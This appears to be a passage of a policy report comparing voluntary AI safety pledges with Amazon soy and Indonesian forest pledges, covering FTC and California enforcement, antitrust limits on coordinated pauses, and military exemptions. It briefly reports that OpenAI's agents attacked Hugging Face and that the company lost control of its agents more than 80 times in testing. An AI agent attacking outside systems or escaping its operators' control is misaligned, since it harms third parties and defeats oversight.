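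Likewise, METR could not have shown that Anthropic had understated its research acceleration if the company had not let it read the private report. When the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began demanding documents from AI companies that October, it started with OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the best disclosure scores in Wang and colleagues' study. A rival that had disclosed less could reasonably conclude that silence was safer, although the FTC's choice doesn't show that it punishes openness, because both companies had also had serious, widely reported incidents.

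### Who has put pressure on AI companies?

Customers could do the most damage to a company that breaks a pledge, but there is little sign that they have. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Mowshowitz considers this growth slow by Anthropic's standards, but blames the quality of its models and customers' dislike of its data retention rules. He also writes that Anthropic struggled that quarter relative to OpenAI, whose agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

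No published figure appears to link a loss of revenue, customers or staff at any AI company to a weakened safety promise. Anthropic might have grown faster if it had kept the old policy, but nobody seems to have measured that.

In the clearest case of a customer leaving, Anthropic was punished for keeping a restriction. President Trump said in February that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after it refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic has since warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

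The prospectus Anthropic filed in October for its share sale has 93 pages of risk factors, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). In it, Anthropic warns investors that its models could develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which could lead to incidents, regulation and damage to its reputation. Its managers evidently think a safety failure could cost the company money, but the warnings also make it harder for a shareholder to argue later that the company hid the danger.

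Outside shareholders will also have little say in how Anthropic is run. According to its *S-1*, a single share held by its co-founders' company will carry 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust generally chooses most of the board. Shareholders who object to a weakened promise can sell their shares, but they cannot outvote the founders.

Employees are harder to replace than shareholders, and Anthropic lists the loss of key staff among its risks. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Digital Market Reports wrote that David Robinson,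 who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". These complaints were more about the companies' general conduct than any particular pledge, and two resignations are not a measurable loss of staff.

Employees' public statements may matter more than whether they leave. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade at above 10%. The website The State of AI pointed out that if Anthropic played down the danger when addressing investors, one of its senior scientists would be on record contradicting it. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general has also quoted a warning from the company's current and former employees.

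Watchdog groups and journalists are good at finding and publicising breaches. METR's reviews and the AI Safety Index, which grades companies, do this for AI. But these groups can't cancel an order or fine anyone, so their influence depends on who reads their findings. Brinsa reports that the FTC plans to ask METR for information. That could give METR's work more weight, though it may also make companies more cautious about what they show evaluators.

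The public is worried about AI but does not distinguish much between companies. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast. Someone who has never paid for an AI model has no subscription to cancel, and general alarm about AI gives no single company a reason to keep its own promises. Worried voters have more influence over officials, who can take a company to court, than over the companies themselves.

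### How a voluntary statement becomes enforceable

Even if no law requires a company to make a safety promise, Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. According to Brinsa, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it matters to the consumer's decision. A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it.

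Suppose a developer tells business customers that it tests its agents only in isolated environments. If those environments are connected to the internet and the company never checked, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive, even though no law required the isolation. The FTC can also act against unfair practices when a company has promised nothing. It must then show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and that the benefits do not outweigh the injury.

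This makes claims about the present much easier to enforce than promises about the future. A regulator can check whether a test environment had internet access last March. If a company promises a future pause and later changes its mind, the regulator would have to show something more, such as that the company never meant to pause or kept advertising the promise after dropping it. On its website, Anthropic (2026) describes how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. An official could check whether the company is meeting a commitment, but would struggle to check whether it is working towards one.

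### The FTC's questions and California's accusations

The FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in the summer, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It confirmed the investigation on 30 September, a day after several of the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). In each demand, which is more than 50 pages long, the FTC asks for documents on security incidents and safeguards. It also asks for marketing materials, which would let it compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

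The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that OpenAI misled the public by repeatedly assuring it that the company monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. The suit relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a legal claim about harm to the community as a whole. OpenAI responded that it had improved safety since the summer, according to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading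 and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026).

| Point | Status when California sued |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 | OpenAI had disclosed it |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | California says OpenAI admitted this to the attorney general's office |
| OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure testing were misleading | Allegation |
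| OpenAI broke its own internal policies | Allegation |
| The attack was foreseeable | Allegation |
| OpenAI or Anthropic deceived consumers under federal law | Under FTC investigation, with no accusation made |

California has another hold over OpenAI. When Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, OpenAI signed a binding agreement that included security commitments, among them an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Unlike the soy traders and the White House signatories, OpenAI had to make an enforceable promise to get something it needed from the state.

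### Does this teach companies to promise less?

One objection to treating pledges as legal claims is that companies will respond by making weaker ones. For example, New York's attorney general sued JBS's American business in February 2024 over its promise to reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2040, arguing that it had "no viable plan" to do so. The suit also cited a JBS statement that it would "eliminate Amazon deforestation from our supply chain within five years".

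A state court dismissed the case in 2025 but allowed the attorney general to try again. Advertising Law Updates' *New York Attorney General Obtains $1.1 Million Settlement* explains that the judge doubted the claims were specific enough, particularly since JBS had already removed the word "committing" from its advertising. JBS then settled without admitting wrongdoing and paid $1.1 million to a farming programme at Cornell University. The attorney general agreed that the payment was not a fine. JBS also agreed that for three years it would call net zero by 2040 a "goal" instead of a "pledge" or "commitment". ESG Dive reported that the company's website soon called the target an "ambition".

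The state challenged the promise as empty and ended up with a weaker one. In response, an AI company's lawyers could replace "we will not deploy" with "we aim to avoid deploying".

However, companies make weak pledges even without lawsuits. The Consumer Goods Forum promised only to "mobilise resources" in 2010, and Anthropic weakened its pause commitment months before the FTC opened its investigation. Weaker wording also has some value. Calling net zero an ambition rather than a commitment gives customers a more accurate idea of what JBS will do, and other companies no longer have to compete with a promise that JBS may never have been able to keep.

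The objection is strongest where the law punishes only false statements, because a company can then protect itself by saying nothing. It is weaker where the law also covers harmful conduct. If OpenAI had never mentioned its monitoring, California would have lost much of its case about misleading assurances but could still have brought the nuisance claim. The FTC's power over unfair practices also does not depend on a company's promises.

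Lawsuits over deception are therefore more likely to make companies describe their safeguards accurately than to make them promise stronger ones. Accurate descriptions would help anyone trying to check a pledge, but such lawsuits give a company little reason to commit to holding back a model.

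## Why did the Amazon Soy Moratorium lose its main signatories in 2026?

Governments can also punish companies for keeping a pledge. On 1 January 2026, a Mato Grosso state law began to deny tax benefits to companies in the Soy Moratorium. Four days later, the trade association Abiove told the state that it and many of its members were leaving the moratorium.

Rajão and colleagues report that farmers added six million hectares of soy in the Amazon up to 2024 but planted only 4% of it on forest land. The pact held and conversion stayed low even while President Jair Bolsonaro's government was dismantling environmental policy. The pact lost its main signatories when a state made companies pay for protecting the forest.

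### What farmers had against it

Brazil's Forest Code requires landowners in the Amazon to keep 80% of their land under native vegetation and lets them clear the rest. The moratorium's signatories agreed not to buy soy grown on any newly cleared land, even if the farmer had a permit to clear it.

The law lets the owner of a 1,000-hectare farm with 850 hectares of forest clear 50 hectares. If the owner plants soy there, the moratorium's working group blocks the farm, and the traders stop buying soy from its old fields too. A private agreement between foreign and Brazilian companies then overrides a right that Congress granted.

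Aprosoja Brasil, the national soy growers' association, also argues that the pact was only a stopgap until Brazil had a proper law, which it got with the 2012 Forest Code. According to UkrAgroConsult's *Brazil's soy sustainability agreement threatened by antitrust investigation*, Aprosoja says the pact restricted sales from 4,000 farms.

Defenders of the moratorium reply that it mostly enforced the law. By Abiove's own count, 97% of the clearing on blocked properties had no authorisation. But that figure leaves out farmers who could legally have cleared land and didn't because they would have lost their buyers. Rajão and colleagues estimate that owners of existing soy farms could legally clear another 835,000 hectares. That averages only about 19 hectares for each of the 43,000 properties, but the land is very unevenly spread among them, so the pact probably cost most soy farmers little and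 some of them a lot.

The soy industry kept growing under the moratorium. The area under soy in the Amazon rose from 1.64 million hectares in 2007/08 to 7.28 million in 2022/23, according to *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade* (2025), the brief in which four political parties (PCdoB, PSOL, Partido Verde and Rede Sustentabilidade) challenged the Mato Grosso law.

Farm groups have also disputed the environmental benefit, giving the Supreme Court a study in which the Brazilian Institute of Competition and Innovation denies that the moratorium reduced deforestation. Experts interviewed for Repórter Brasil's *Estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF* (2026) found flaws in the study's methods.

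### A tax law aimed at the pledge

The governor of Mato Grosso, Brazil's top soy-producing state, signed Law 12,709 on 24 October 2024. The law does not mention the moratorium, but one of the state deputies behind it wrote that companies in such pacts should face "legal consequences".

Article 2 denies tax benefits and public land to companies that join agreements or "any other forms of commitments" restricting farming where environmental law does not. A company that breaks the rule loses its benefits at once and must repay what it wrongly received that year. The law exempts sales that follow stricter rules to comply with the buying country's law. The exemption would therefore cover sales that comply with a European import ban, but not sales that only follow a European supermarket's own policy.

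The state's defenders said the law still let companies join any agreement they liked. According to Dino's summary of their case in *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT*, the law only set conditions for receiving incentives and land. They also argued that poor Amazon municipalities were losing the use of farmland to restrictions that no legislature had passed.

Estimates of the money at stake differ widely. In the Associated Press article *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land could spur deforestation*, Lucas Beber, president of the Mato Grosso growers' association, cites state estimates that companies in the pact received about 4 billion reais ($743.5 million) a year. UkrAgroConsult gives a total of 4.7 billion reais for 2019–2024, which is less than 0.8 billion a year. Even the lower estimate is roughly $150 million a year, and a company could keep its share by leaving a voluntary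 agreement.

Supreme Court (STF) justice Flávio Dino first suspended the whole law. He later restored Article 2 from 1 January 2026, reasoning that a state does not have to grant new tax benefits to companies that demand more than the law does. In his vote in STF's *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT* (2025), Justice Edson Fachin quotes that reasoning and dissents from it.

### The cartel case

The second attack came from the competition authority, CADE, after a complaint by the agriculture committee of Brazil's lower house. On 18 August 2025, CADE's investigators opened a case against Abiove, the exporters' association Anec and 30 trading companies. The investigators saw the moratorium as an agreement between competitors about whom to buy from. If CADE convicted the companies, it could fine each one 0.1% to 20% of a year's turnover, which is 50 million to 10 billion reais for a trader with a turnover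 of 50 billion.

CADE's investigators also ordered the working group to stop its audits, stop sharing lists of farms and take its documents offline. Competition authorities usually worry about rivals comparing prices, but CADE commissioner Carlos Jacques argued that exchanging information about suppliers and sales volumes can also weaken competition. The list of blocked farms was information about suppliers, and the traders could not have applied a common rule without it.

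CADE, Brazil's competition regulator, suspended the moratorium but did not ban its criteria. Its superintendent, Alexandre Barreto de Souza, wrote that companies wishing to apply them "must do so independently", according to Tuoi Tre News' *Brazil regulator suspends soy moratorium, orders probe of exporters*. Greenpeace blamed the farm lobby for the suspension.

The order never properly took effect. A federal judge suspended it within a week, according to Tridge's *Brazilian court blocks lifting of soy moratorium* (2025). On 30 September CADE's tribunal upheld it but delayed it until 1 January 2026, the day Article 2 was due to apply. Abiove then asked the Supreme Court to halt every case about the moratorium's legality. Dino (2025) agreed on 5 November in *Tutela Provisória Incidental na Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade 7.774 Mato Grosso*, halting the CADE case along with the others.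 He wrote that no Supreme Court decision so far supported the idea that the moratorium was illegal.

### Why the traders left in January

By New Year's Day the cartel case was on hold and the tax law was in force, which suggests that the tax law was the traders' immediate reason for leaving. *Major Brazilian grain traders quit Amazon conservation pact* (Reuters, 2026) also calls the law a key factor, and Reuters had reported a week earlier that traders were preparing to leave to keep their tax benefits. Still, Dino's order pausing the cartel case was temporary, so the risk of a fine may have made leaving more attractive.

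The traders may also have welcomed an excuse to leave. A company that drops a pledge under legal pressure can blame the state, and Abiove has not suggested that its members would return if the pressure ended. But Abiove was still defending the pact in court two months before it left, though it also had to consider its members' exposure to fines and damages.

A state needs to do little to make a company leave a pledge. In the earlier invented example, breaking the pledge saved a company $30 million but lost it an expected $40 million in orders, so it kept the pledge. If the state takes away a $15 million tax benefit from companies that keep the pledge, breaking it saves $45 million, which is more than the expected loss. The company then leaves, even though its customers are as demanding as before.

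Signatories could also leave at any time without a penalty, according to the four parties' brief. Once one large trader had left and kept its tax benefits, it could have offered farmers better prices than the traders that stayed, so each company had a reason not to be the last to leave.

Poultry World's *Grain traders abandon Soy Moratorium as tax incentives end* reports that 20 institutions left on 5 January. Abiove said only that it had "initiated talks" on leaving, but it and about two-thirds of the participating companies had already disappeared from the moratorium's website that day.

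### What remained by late 2026

If those 20 were about two-thirds of the total, around ten companies stayed, and they probably handle little of the crop. Large multinationals that had signed the moratorium sold about 60% of Amazon soy, and the biggest of them, including Bunge, Cargill, ADM, Cofco and Louis Dreyfus, belong to Abiove.

On 12 August 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the moratorium did not violate the constitution and ended all the court and administrative cases against it, including CADE's, as O Tempo's *STF extingue todos os processos sobre Moratória da Soja na Justiça* (2026) reports. But it also upheld the parts of the Mato Grosso and Rondônia laws that deny tax benefits and land to participants. States must wait 90 days or until the following year, depending on the case, before they withdraw a benefit.

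*STF valida moratória da soja, mas mantém restrições* (Macia, 2026) describes how the justices divided. Dino and four others held that companies may choose whom they buy soy from and that the state may choose whom it subsidises. Fachin agreed that the pact was valid but argued that a state should not use taxes to penalise companies for protecting more than the law requires. Three other justices wanted CADE, rather than the court, to judge the pact.

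The traders did not rejoin the moratorium. *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium* (Sá Pessoa, 2026) reports that Abiove welcomed the end of "years of legal uncertainty" but spoke of the moratorium in the past tense. The Mato Grosso growers promised to fight any agreement that recreates it. Greenpeace Brazil's Angela Barbarulo called the court's recognition of the pact "enormously important" but saw a contradiction in upholding laws that weaken it. On 30 November, *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia* (Garattoni, 2026) still described the moratorium as abandoned.

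The ruling removed the threat of a cartel conviction but left the tax penalty in place, and the pact was not revived. This suggests that the tax penalty did more than the cartel threat to push the traders out. Other states have copied the penalty. Valor International lists Tocantins and Maranhão alongside Mato Grosso and Rondônia.

No joint replacement has emerged. Abiove has left conservation commitments to each company and said that the expertise from twenty years of monitoring would not be lost. DW's *Brazil's soy giants clear way for deforestation* (2026) reports that Abiove named the Forest Code as its standard. An Environment Ministry official told the Associated Press that companies still face penalties for buying soy from illegally cleared land. The rules therefore change mainly for land that farmers have cleared with a permit since 2008, or will clear with one in the future.

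Companies that make individual promises may also lose tax benefits under the tax laws. The challengers read the phrase "any other forms of commitments" in the Mato Grosso law as broad enough to cover a company's internal buying policy. Dino's majority protected a trader's freedom to have such a policy, but did not protect the tax benefits of a trader that has one.

DW reports that 14 European buyers, including Lidl and Aldi, objected and said they would stop buying soy products unless the supply chain remained fully traceable. But traceability is a weaker demand than the moratorium, because soy grown on a field cleared last year can still be traceable. The European Union had also postponed its rule against imports linked to deforestation. If that rule had been in force, traders could have used the exception in the Mato Grosso law to keep stricter standards for soy bound for Europe.

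### How much forest is at risk?

The forecasts sound as though they conflict, but they count different things.

| Estimate | What it counts | Why to be careful |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30% more Amazon deforestation by 2045 | Extra clearing after the pact ends | Preliminary, and an upper figure |
| 13 million hectares at risk | All native vegetation on farms that grow soy | Shows what is exposed, not what farmers will clear |
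| 1.4 million hectares over ten years | Extra clearing on private land near roads or grain stores | Assumes the pact's past effect was as large as the 2020 estimate |
| 150,000 more hectares of soy in Mato Grosso | New planting | Some or all of it may be on old pasture |

The 30% figure comes from the Amazon Environmental Research Institute (IPAM), a Brazilian research group. DW does not give the assumptions behind it, so it is hard to judge how likely the upper figure is. The last row is a forecast by Eduardo Vanin, a soy analyst at the financial firm Marex. He does not expect a dramatic rise in deforestation, but he told DW that ending the moratorium would make it easier to clear forest.

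Rajão and colleagues found 13.9 million hectares of native vegetation on soy farms, of which owners could legally clear only 835,000 hectares (6%). They fear that the rest could be cleared illegally, because the traders' checks had discouraged illegal clearing too. Whether this happens depends heavily on how well the government enforces the Forest Code.

Sá Pessoa cites a much larger area open to legal clearing, about the size of Portugal. That is consistent with Rajão and colleagues, who put the 835,000 hectares at 8% of the Amazon's legal surplus, the forest that landowners may legally clear. The total is then about 10 million hectares, slightly more than Portugal. Most of this forest is therefore on properties that do not grow soy yet, and the moratorium had given their owners a reason not to start.

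It is too early to tell from deforestation data whether the traders' exit has led to more clearing. Deforestation in the Amazon fell to its lowest level in a decade under President Lula, but the decline began well before the traders left. Brazilian farmers sow soy from about September, so the crop now in the ground is the first they planted knowing that the main buyers had left the moratorium. Land cleared this year may also be used as pasture for several years before anyone grows soy on it.

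### Indonesia's joint pledge lasted less than two years

Something similar had happened to a palm oil pledge a decade earlier. At the UN climate summit in September 2014, Wilmar, Golden Agri-Resources, Cargill and Asian Agri signed the Indonesian Palm Oil Pledge, with support from the country's chamber of commerce. Musim Mas and Astra Agro Lestari joined later. The companies promised to keep deforestation out of their supply chains and to encourage the government to write similar standards into law.

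Officials in Jakarta objected that a group of companies was setting stricter rules than the state, and that smallholders who could not meet them would lose their buyers. Indonesia's competition commission also looked into whether the pledge could amount to a cartel. The signatories dissolved the pledge in July 2016, saying that new government policies had made it unnecessary.

The complaints, including the appeal to national sovereignty, were nearly the same as in Brazil. But the Indonesian companies kept their individual policies, and companies with such policies still controlled most of the region's refining capacity in 2020. Companies can continue to restrain themselves after a joint pledge ends if each still has its own reasons. Brazil's traders have less reason to do so, because a strict policy may now cost them money.

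### Why an effective pledge resembles a cartel

Competition law poses a problem that better pledge design cannot entirely solve. A forest pledge works better when it covers more of the market and the companies share one list of offenders. But competitors that together control most of a market, exchange information about suppliers and jointly refuse to buy from some of them look very much like a buyers' cartel. Rajão and colleagues count the lower prices that blocked farmers got elsewhere as a deterrent to clearing, but a competition lawyer could count them as harm to the farmers.

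A pledge by a few small companies would raise less suspicion, but it would also protect less forest.

### Could AI companies legally agree to slow down?

An agreement among AI developers to delay their strongest models would face the same objection. Companies that should be competing would be deciding together to make customers wait for better products. US law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements among rivals to limit supply.

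An agreement to limit competition may violate US antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence because a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The usual argument for a joint AI pause, that racing leads companies to cut corners on safety, closely resembles the engineers' argument. A court might still accept a narrower agreement, such as a common testing standard, if its benefits to customers outweighed the harm to competition.

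Legal scholars have seen the difficulty for some time. In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examined ways AI developers might cooperate on safety and found tensions with competition law. One example was OpenAI's promise in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers should also pause related work. They thought the scheme promising but singled out antitrust law as an obstacle.

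Frontier safety frameworks mostly avoid the antitrust problem because each company writes its own, much as CADE wanted the soy traders to do. But this means no company can count on its rivals to hold back too. Competitor clauses partly solve this, but they carry some legal risk if they start to look like an invitation to collude, which the FTC has treated as unfair competition in other industries.

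Sharing evidence would be easier to defend if it went through a third party. In one version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a single auditor tests several developers' models, so the developers would not need to show one another their results. The soy traders' working group, by contrast, included the competitors. Even with an auditor, though, an agreement to pause whenever the auditor warned of a danger would still be an agreement between rivals.

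European competition rules are somewhat more permissive. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors include a chapter on sustainability agreements. It treats common standards more favorably if any company may join, members may go further on their own, and sensitive information isn't exchanged unnecessarily. The Commission wrote the chapter mainly with environmental and social goals in mind, so it is unclear how much it would help AI developers planning a pause.

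The safest route is through the government. US companies may jointly lobby for a law without breaking antitrust rules, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for government action rather than a private deal. Governments can also authorise cooperation directly. In 2020, during the pandemic, the US government used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate under its supervision and gave them a defence against antitrust claims.

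That protection is only as dependable as the government's support. In 2019, after Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California on stricter emissions limits than the Trump administration wanted, the US Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation of the four carmakers. It dropped the case a few months later, but companies considering a similar agreement had seen that cooperating with one government could get them investigated by another.

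A government that wanted faster AI development would not need competition law. It could withhold contracts, as the Pentagon dispute with Anthropic suggests, or withdraw tax breaks, as Mato Grosso did. Many US states exempt data centres from sales tax, and a state could in principle deny the exemption to any developer that joins a pact to slow down. The developer would still be free to keep its promise, as the soy traders were, but keeping it would cost more with each new data centre.

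## What happens when a pledge conflicts with a strategic priority?

Mato Grosso withdrew tax benefits from companies that protected more forest than the law required. A government can escape its own promise more easily, by exempting the projects it values most. A strategic exemption is an exception, written or unwritten, for an aim the government ranks above the promise, such as food supply, energy or defence. Indonesia has written such exemptions into promises at the start, added them later, and created them by reinterpreting words it had already signed.

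### Indonesia's forest moratorium

In 2010 Norway pledged $1 billion to reward Indonesia for cutting emissions from deforestation. In May 2011 President Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono ordered officials to stop issuing new licences for peatland and primary forest (old forest that people have left largely intact). The order initially covered 69 million hectares, nearly twice the area of Germany, but companies that already had licences could keep using them.

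Indonesia's moratorium on new forest licences had exceptions from the start. According to *Forest License Moratorium Instruction*, a legal summary, officials could still issue licences for "vital national development", such as geothermal energy, oil and gas, electricity, rice and sugar cane. When President Joko Widodo made the moratorium permanent in 2019, the list grew to include corn, sago, soybeans and cassava, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *Gov’t Stops Issuance of New Permit for Primary Forests, Peatlands*. Neither list limits the area that can be licensed.

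Land could also drop out of the moratorium when officials redrew its map. Tempo's *Jokowi Makes Moratorium on Forest Clearance Permanent* reports that the mapped area had shrunk from 69.1 to 66.1 million hectares by the time the moratorium became permanent. Greenpeace said it had found permits for palm oil, pulpwood, logging and mining on 1.6 million hectares of the original area. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, counted 6.5 million hectares of primary forest left out of the permanent moratorium in Papua province alone.

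Groom, Palmer and Sileci (2022), in *Carbon emissions reductions from Indonesia’s moratorium on forest concessions are cost-effective*, tested whether the moratorium had slowed clearing despite these gaps. They matched 1.2 km squares of land inside the moratorium with squares outside it that had similar terrain and distance to markets, then compared them using difference-in-differences, correcting for earlier trends.

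By this method, the moratorium had saved about 117,000 hectares of dryland forest by 2018. A simpler method without the correction for earlier trends gives 150,000 hectares, which is still only 0.22% of the land under the moratorium. The researchers detected no effect on peatland and found no sign of leakage across the moratorium's boundaries.

Norway got good value, since the emissions reductions were worth far more than the $56.2 million it had offered, at the agreed price of $5 a tonne. But they amounted to only 3–4% of what Indonesia had promised to cut by 2030.

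The study does not show how much the exceptions contributed to this disappointing result. Much of the protected forest was on land that companies had little reason to clear. District governments also redesignated forest land and then often licensed it to companies.

### Three million hectares for food and fuel

The exception for rice and sugar cane matters most in Merauke, a district of South Papua. Yudhoyono started a farming project there in 2010, a year before the moratorium, which may explain why those two crops were on the original list. The project stalled, but Widodo revived it in 2023 as a National Strategic Project, and his successor, Prabowo Subianto, has accelerated it. Human Rights Watch (2026) puts the planned area at nearly three million hectares of forest and swampland. Nusantara Atlas, which tracks clearing by satellite, describes plans for up to one million hectares of rice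 and two million of sugar cane. The sugar cane is for bioethanol, so the project is meant to supply fuel as well as food.

The project's three million hectares are about 4% of the area the moratorium first covered, but 20 times the higher estimate of the forest the moratorium had saved by 2018. The comparison is rough because the project area includes grassland and may include land that was never on the moratorium map.

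Most of the project has not yet been carried out. According to the indigenous rights group Pusaka, workers had cleared more than 11,000 hectares by late 2024 (Japan Times, 2025). In 2026 the campaign group Rainforest Rescue counted 10,525 hectares cleared for rice alone, about 1% of the area planned for that crop (*Geodata reveals rampant deforestation in Papua*). Builders had also finished 60 km of a 135 km road through the plantations.

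The moratorium's food exceptions don't include oil palm, but the government has opened forest to it by rezoning. *Indigenous communities oppose Papua forest rezoning for palm oil* (Jong, 2026) reports that two Ministry of Forestry decrees reclassify 486,939 hectares of forest in Merauke and two neighbouring districts as non-forest land, which companies can now apply to clear for oil palm. The area is more than three times the higher estimate of what the moratorium had saved by 2018. Indigenous communities have formally objected and say nobody consulted them.

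### What Indonesia thought it had signed in Glasgow

The UK government, which hosted the 2021 climate summit, announced the Glasgow declaration on 2 November as a pledge to end deforestation. The next day Indonesia's environment minister, Siti Nurbaya Bakar, wrote that forcing her country to reach zero deforestation by 2030 would be "clearly inappropriate and unfair". She added that development must not stop in the name of carbon emissions or deforestation. Mahendra Siregar, the deputy foreign minister, said it was "false and misleading" to call the declaration a zero-deforestation pledge.

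Indonesia could reasonably read the declaration as a net target, because the text never uses the words "zero deforestation" and promises "sustainable development" alongside the forest goal. But anyone who had relied on the UK's announcement would have expected something much stricter from a country with one of the world's largest rainforests.

### Brazil's special licence

Brazil also endorsed the Glasgow declaration and later added an exemption to its own environmental rules. In July 2025 its Congress passed a law that loosened environmental licensing and created a special licence for projects the government considers strategic. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva vetoed parts of the law in August but brought the special licence into force immediately through a provisional measure. Congress then made the measure permanent, and Lula signed it in December 2025 as Law 15,300.

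Under the law, a government council proposes which projects count as strategic, and the licensing agency has at most twelve months to decide on each one. A project can qualify even if it may cause serious environmental damage, but the developer must still submit an environmental impact study. The law also treats rebuilding some existing highways as strategic. Campaigners fear this will speed up work on the BR-319, which runs from Manaus to Porto Velho through largely intact Amazon forest. Loggers and ranchers usually follow new roads through the Amazon.

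The special licence mainly gives officials less time to find reasons to refuse a project. An agency can still refuse one, and the licence does not cancel Brazil's promise to stop forest loss.

### Which exemptions are easiest to see?

Exemptions written in from the start are the easiest to see because they are in the same document as the promise. Norway could read the exemptions for rice and sugar cane in 2011. To find an exemption that a government added later, an outsider has to follow new laws or compare versions. Reinterpretation is the hardest to detect because the text stays the same. Indonesia's minister was unusually open about it, since she could have quietly applied the net reading until 2030.

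However, even a visible exemption can turn out much larger than outsiders expected. Nobody could have predicted from the words "rice and sugar cane" how much of Merauke the government would want to plant fifteen years later.

### AI companies and the military

AI companies have made similar exemptions for defence. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy for customers banned "military and warfare" uses by name. OpenAI then deleted those words, which allowed armed forces to become customers, but it kept a ban on using its models to harm people or develop weapons. The company said it wanted to allow national security work such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It had presented the new policy as a clearer version of the old one, and the deletion became widely known only when the news site The Intercept reported it.

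That December, OpenAI agreed to work with the defence company Anduril on systems to protect US forces from drones. OpenAI considered this consistent with its policy because the systems were defensive. The distinction is reasonable, but few readers of a ban on developing weapons would have guessed that it allowed anti-drone systems.

Google's exemption was broader. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage, the company published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed the whole list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments on technology that supports national security. In its new principles,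 Google promises human oversight and respect for international law, and commits to projects whose benefits substantially outweigh their risks. Outsiders could have proved a breach of the old rule by showing that Google was building a weapon, but to prove a breach of the new one they would have to show that Google had weighed the benefits and risks wrongly.

Lawmakers have mostly exempted defence from the start. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. If a police force later uses such a system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies. The exclusion has a legal basis, since the EU's treaties leave national security to its members, but it means that Europe's main AI law doesn't cover autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. The Council of Europe's AI convention, also from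 2024, leaves out national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security.

| Kind of exemption | Forests | AI | How outsiders can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written in from the start | Energy, rice and sugar cane in Indonesia's 2011 moratorium | Military systems in the EU AI Act | Read the text |
| Added later | More crops in 2019; Brazil's special licence | OpenAI's deletion in 2024; Google's in 2025 | Compare versions |
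| Created by reinterpretation | Indonesia's reading of the Glasgow declaration | OpenAI's view that anti-drone work is consistent with its weapons ban | Watch what the signatory says and does |

### The two limits Anthropic would not drop

Anthropic also relaxed some of its rules for the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a special usage policy for the Pentagon, which allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations. The policy still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system attacks people without a human deciding on each target.

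The Pentagon accepted these limits at first. While they were in place, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it began to demand a contract allowing "all lawful uses".

Anthropic argued that lawmakers had not foreseen the surveillance AI makes possible, so a lawful use could still be one the company had promised to prevent. The wording would also have let officials permit new uses by reinterpreting the law, without asking Anthropic.

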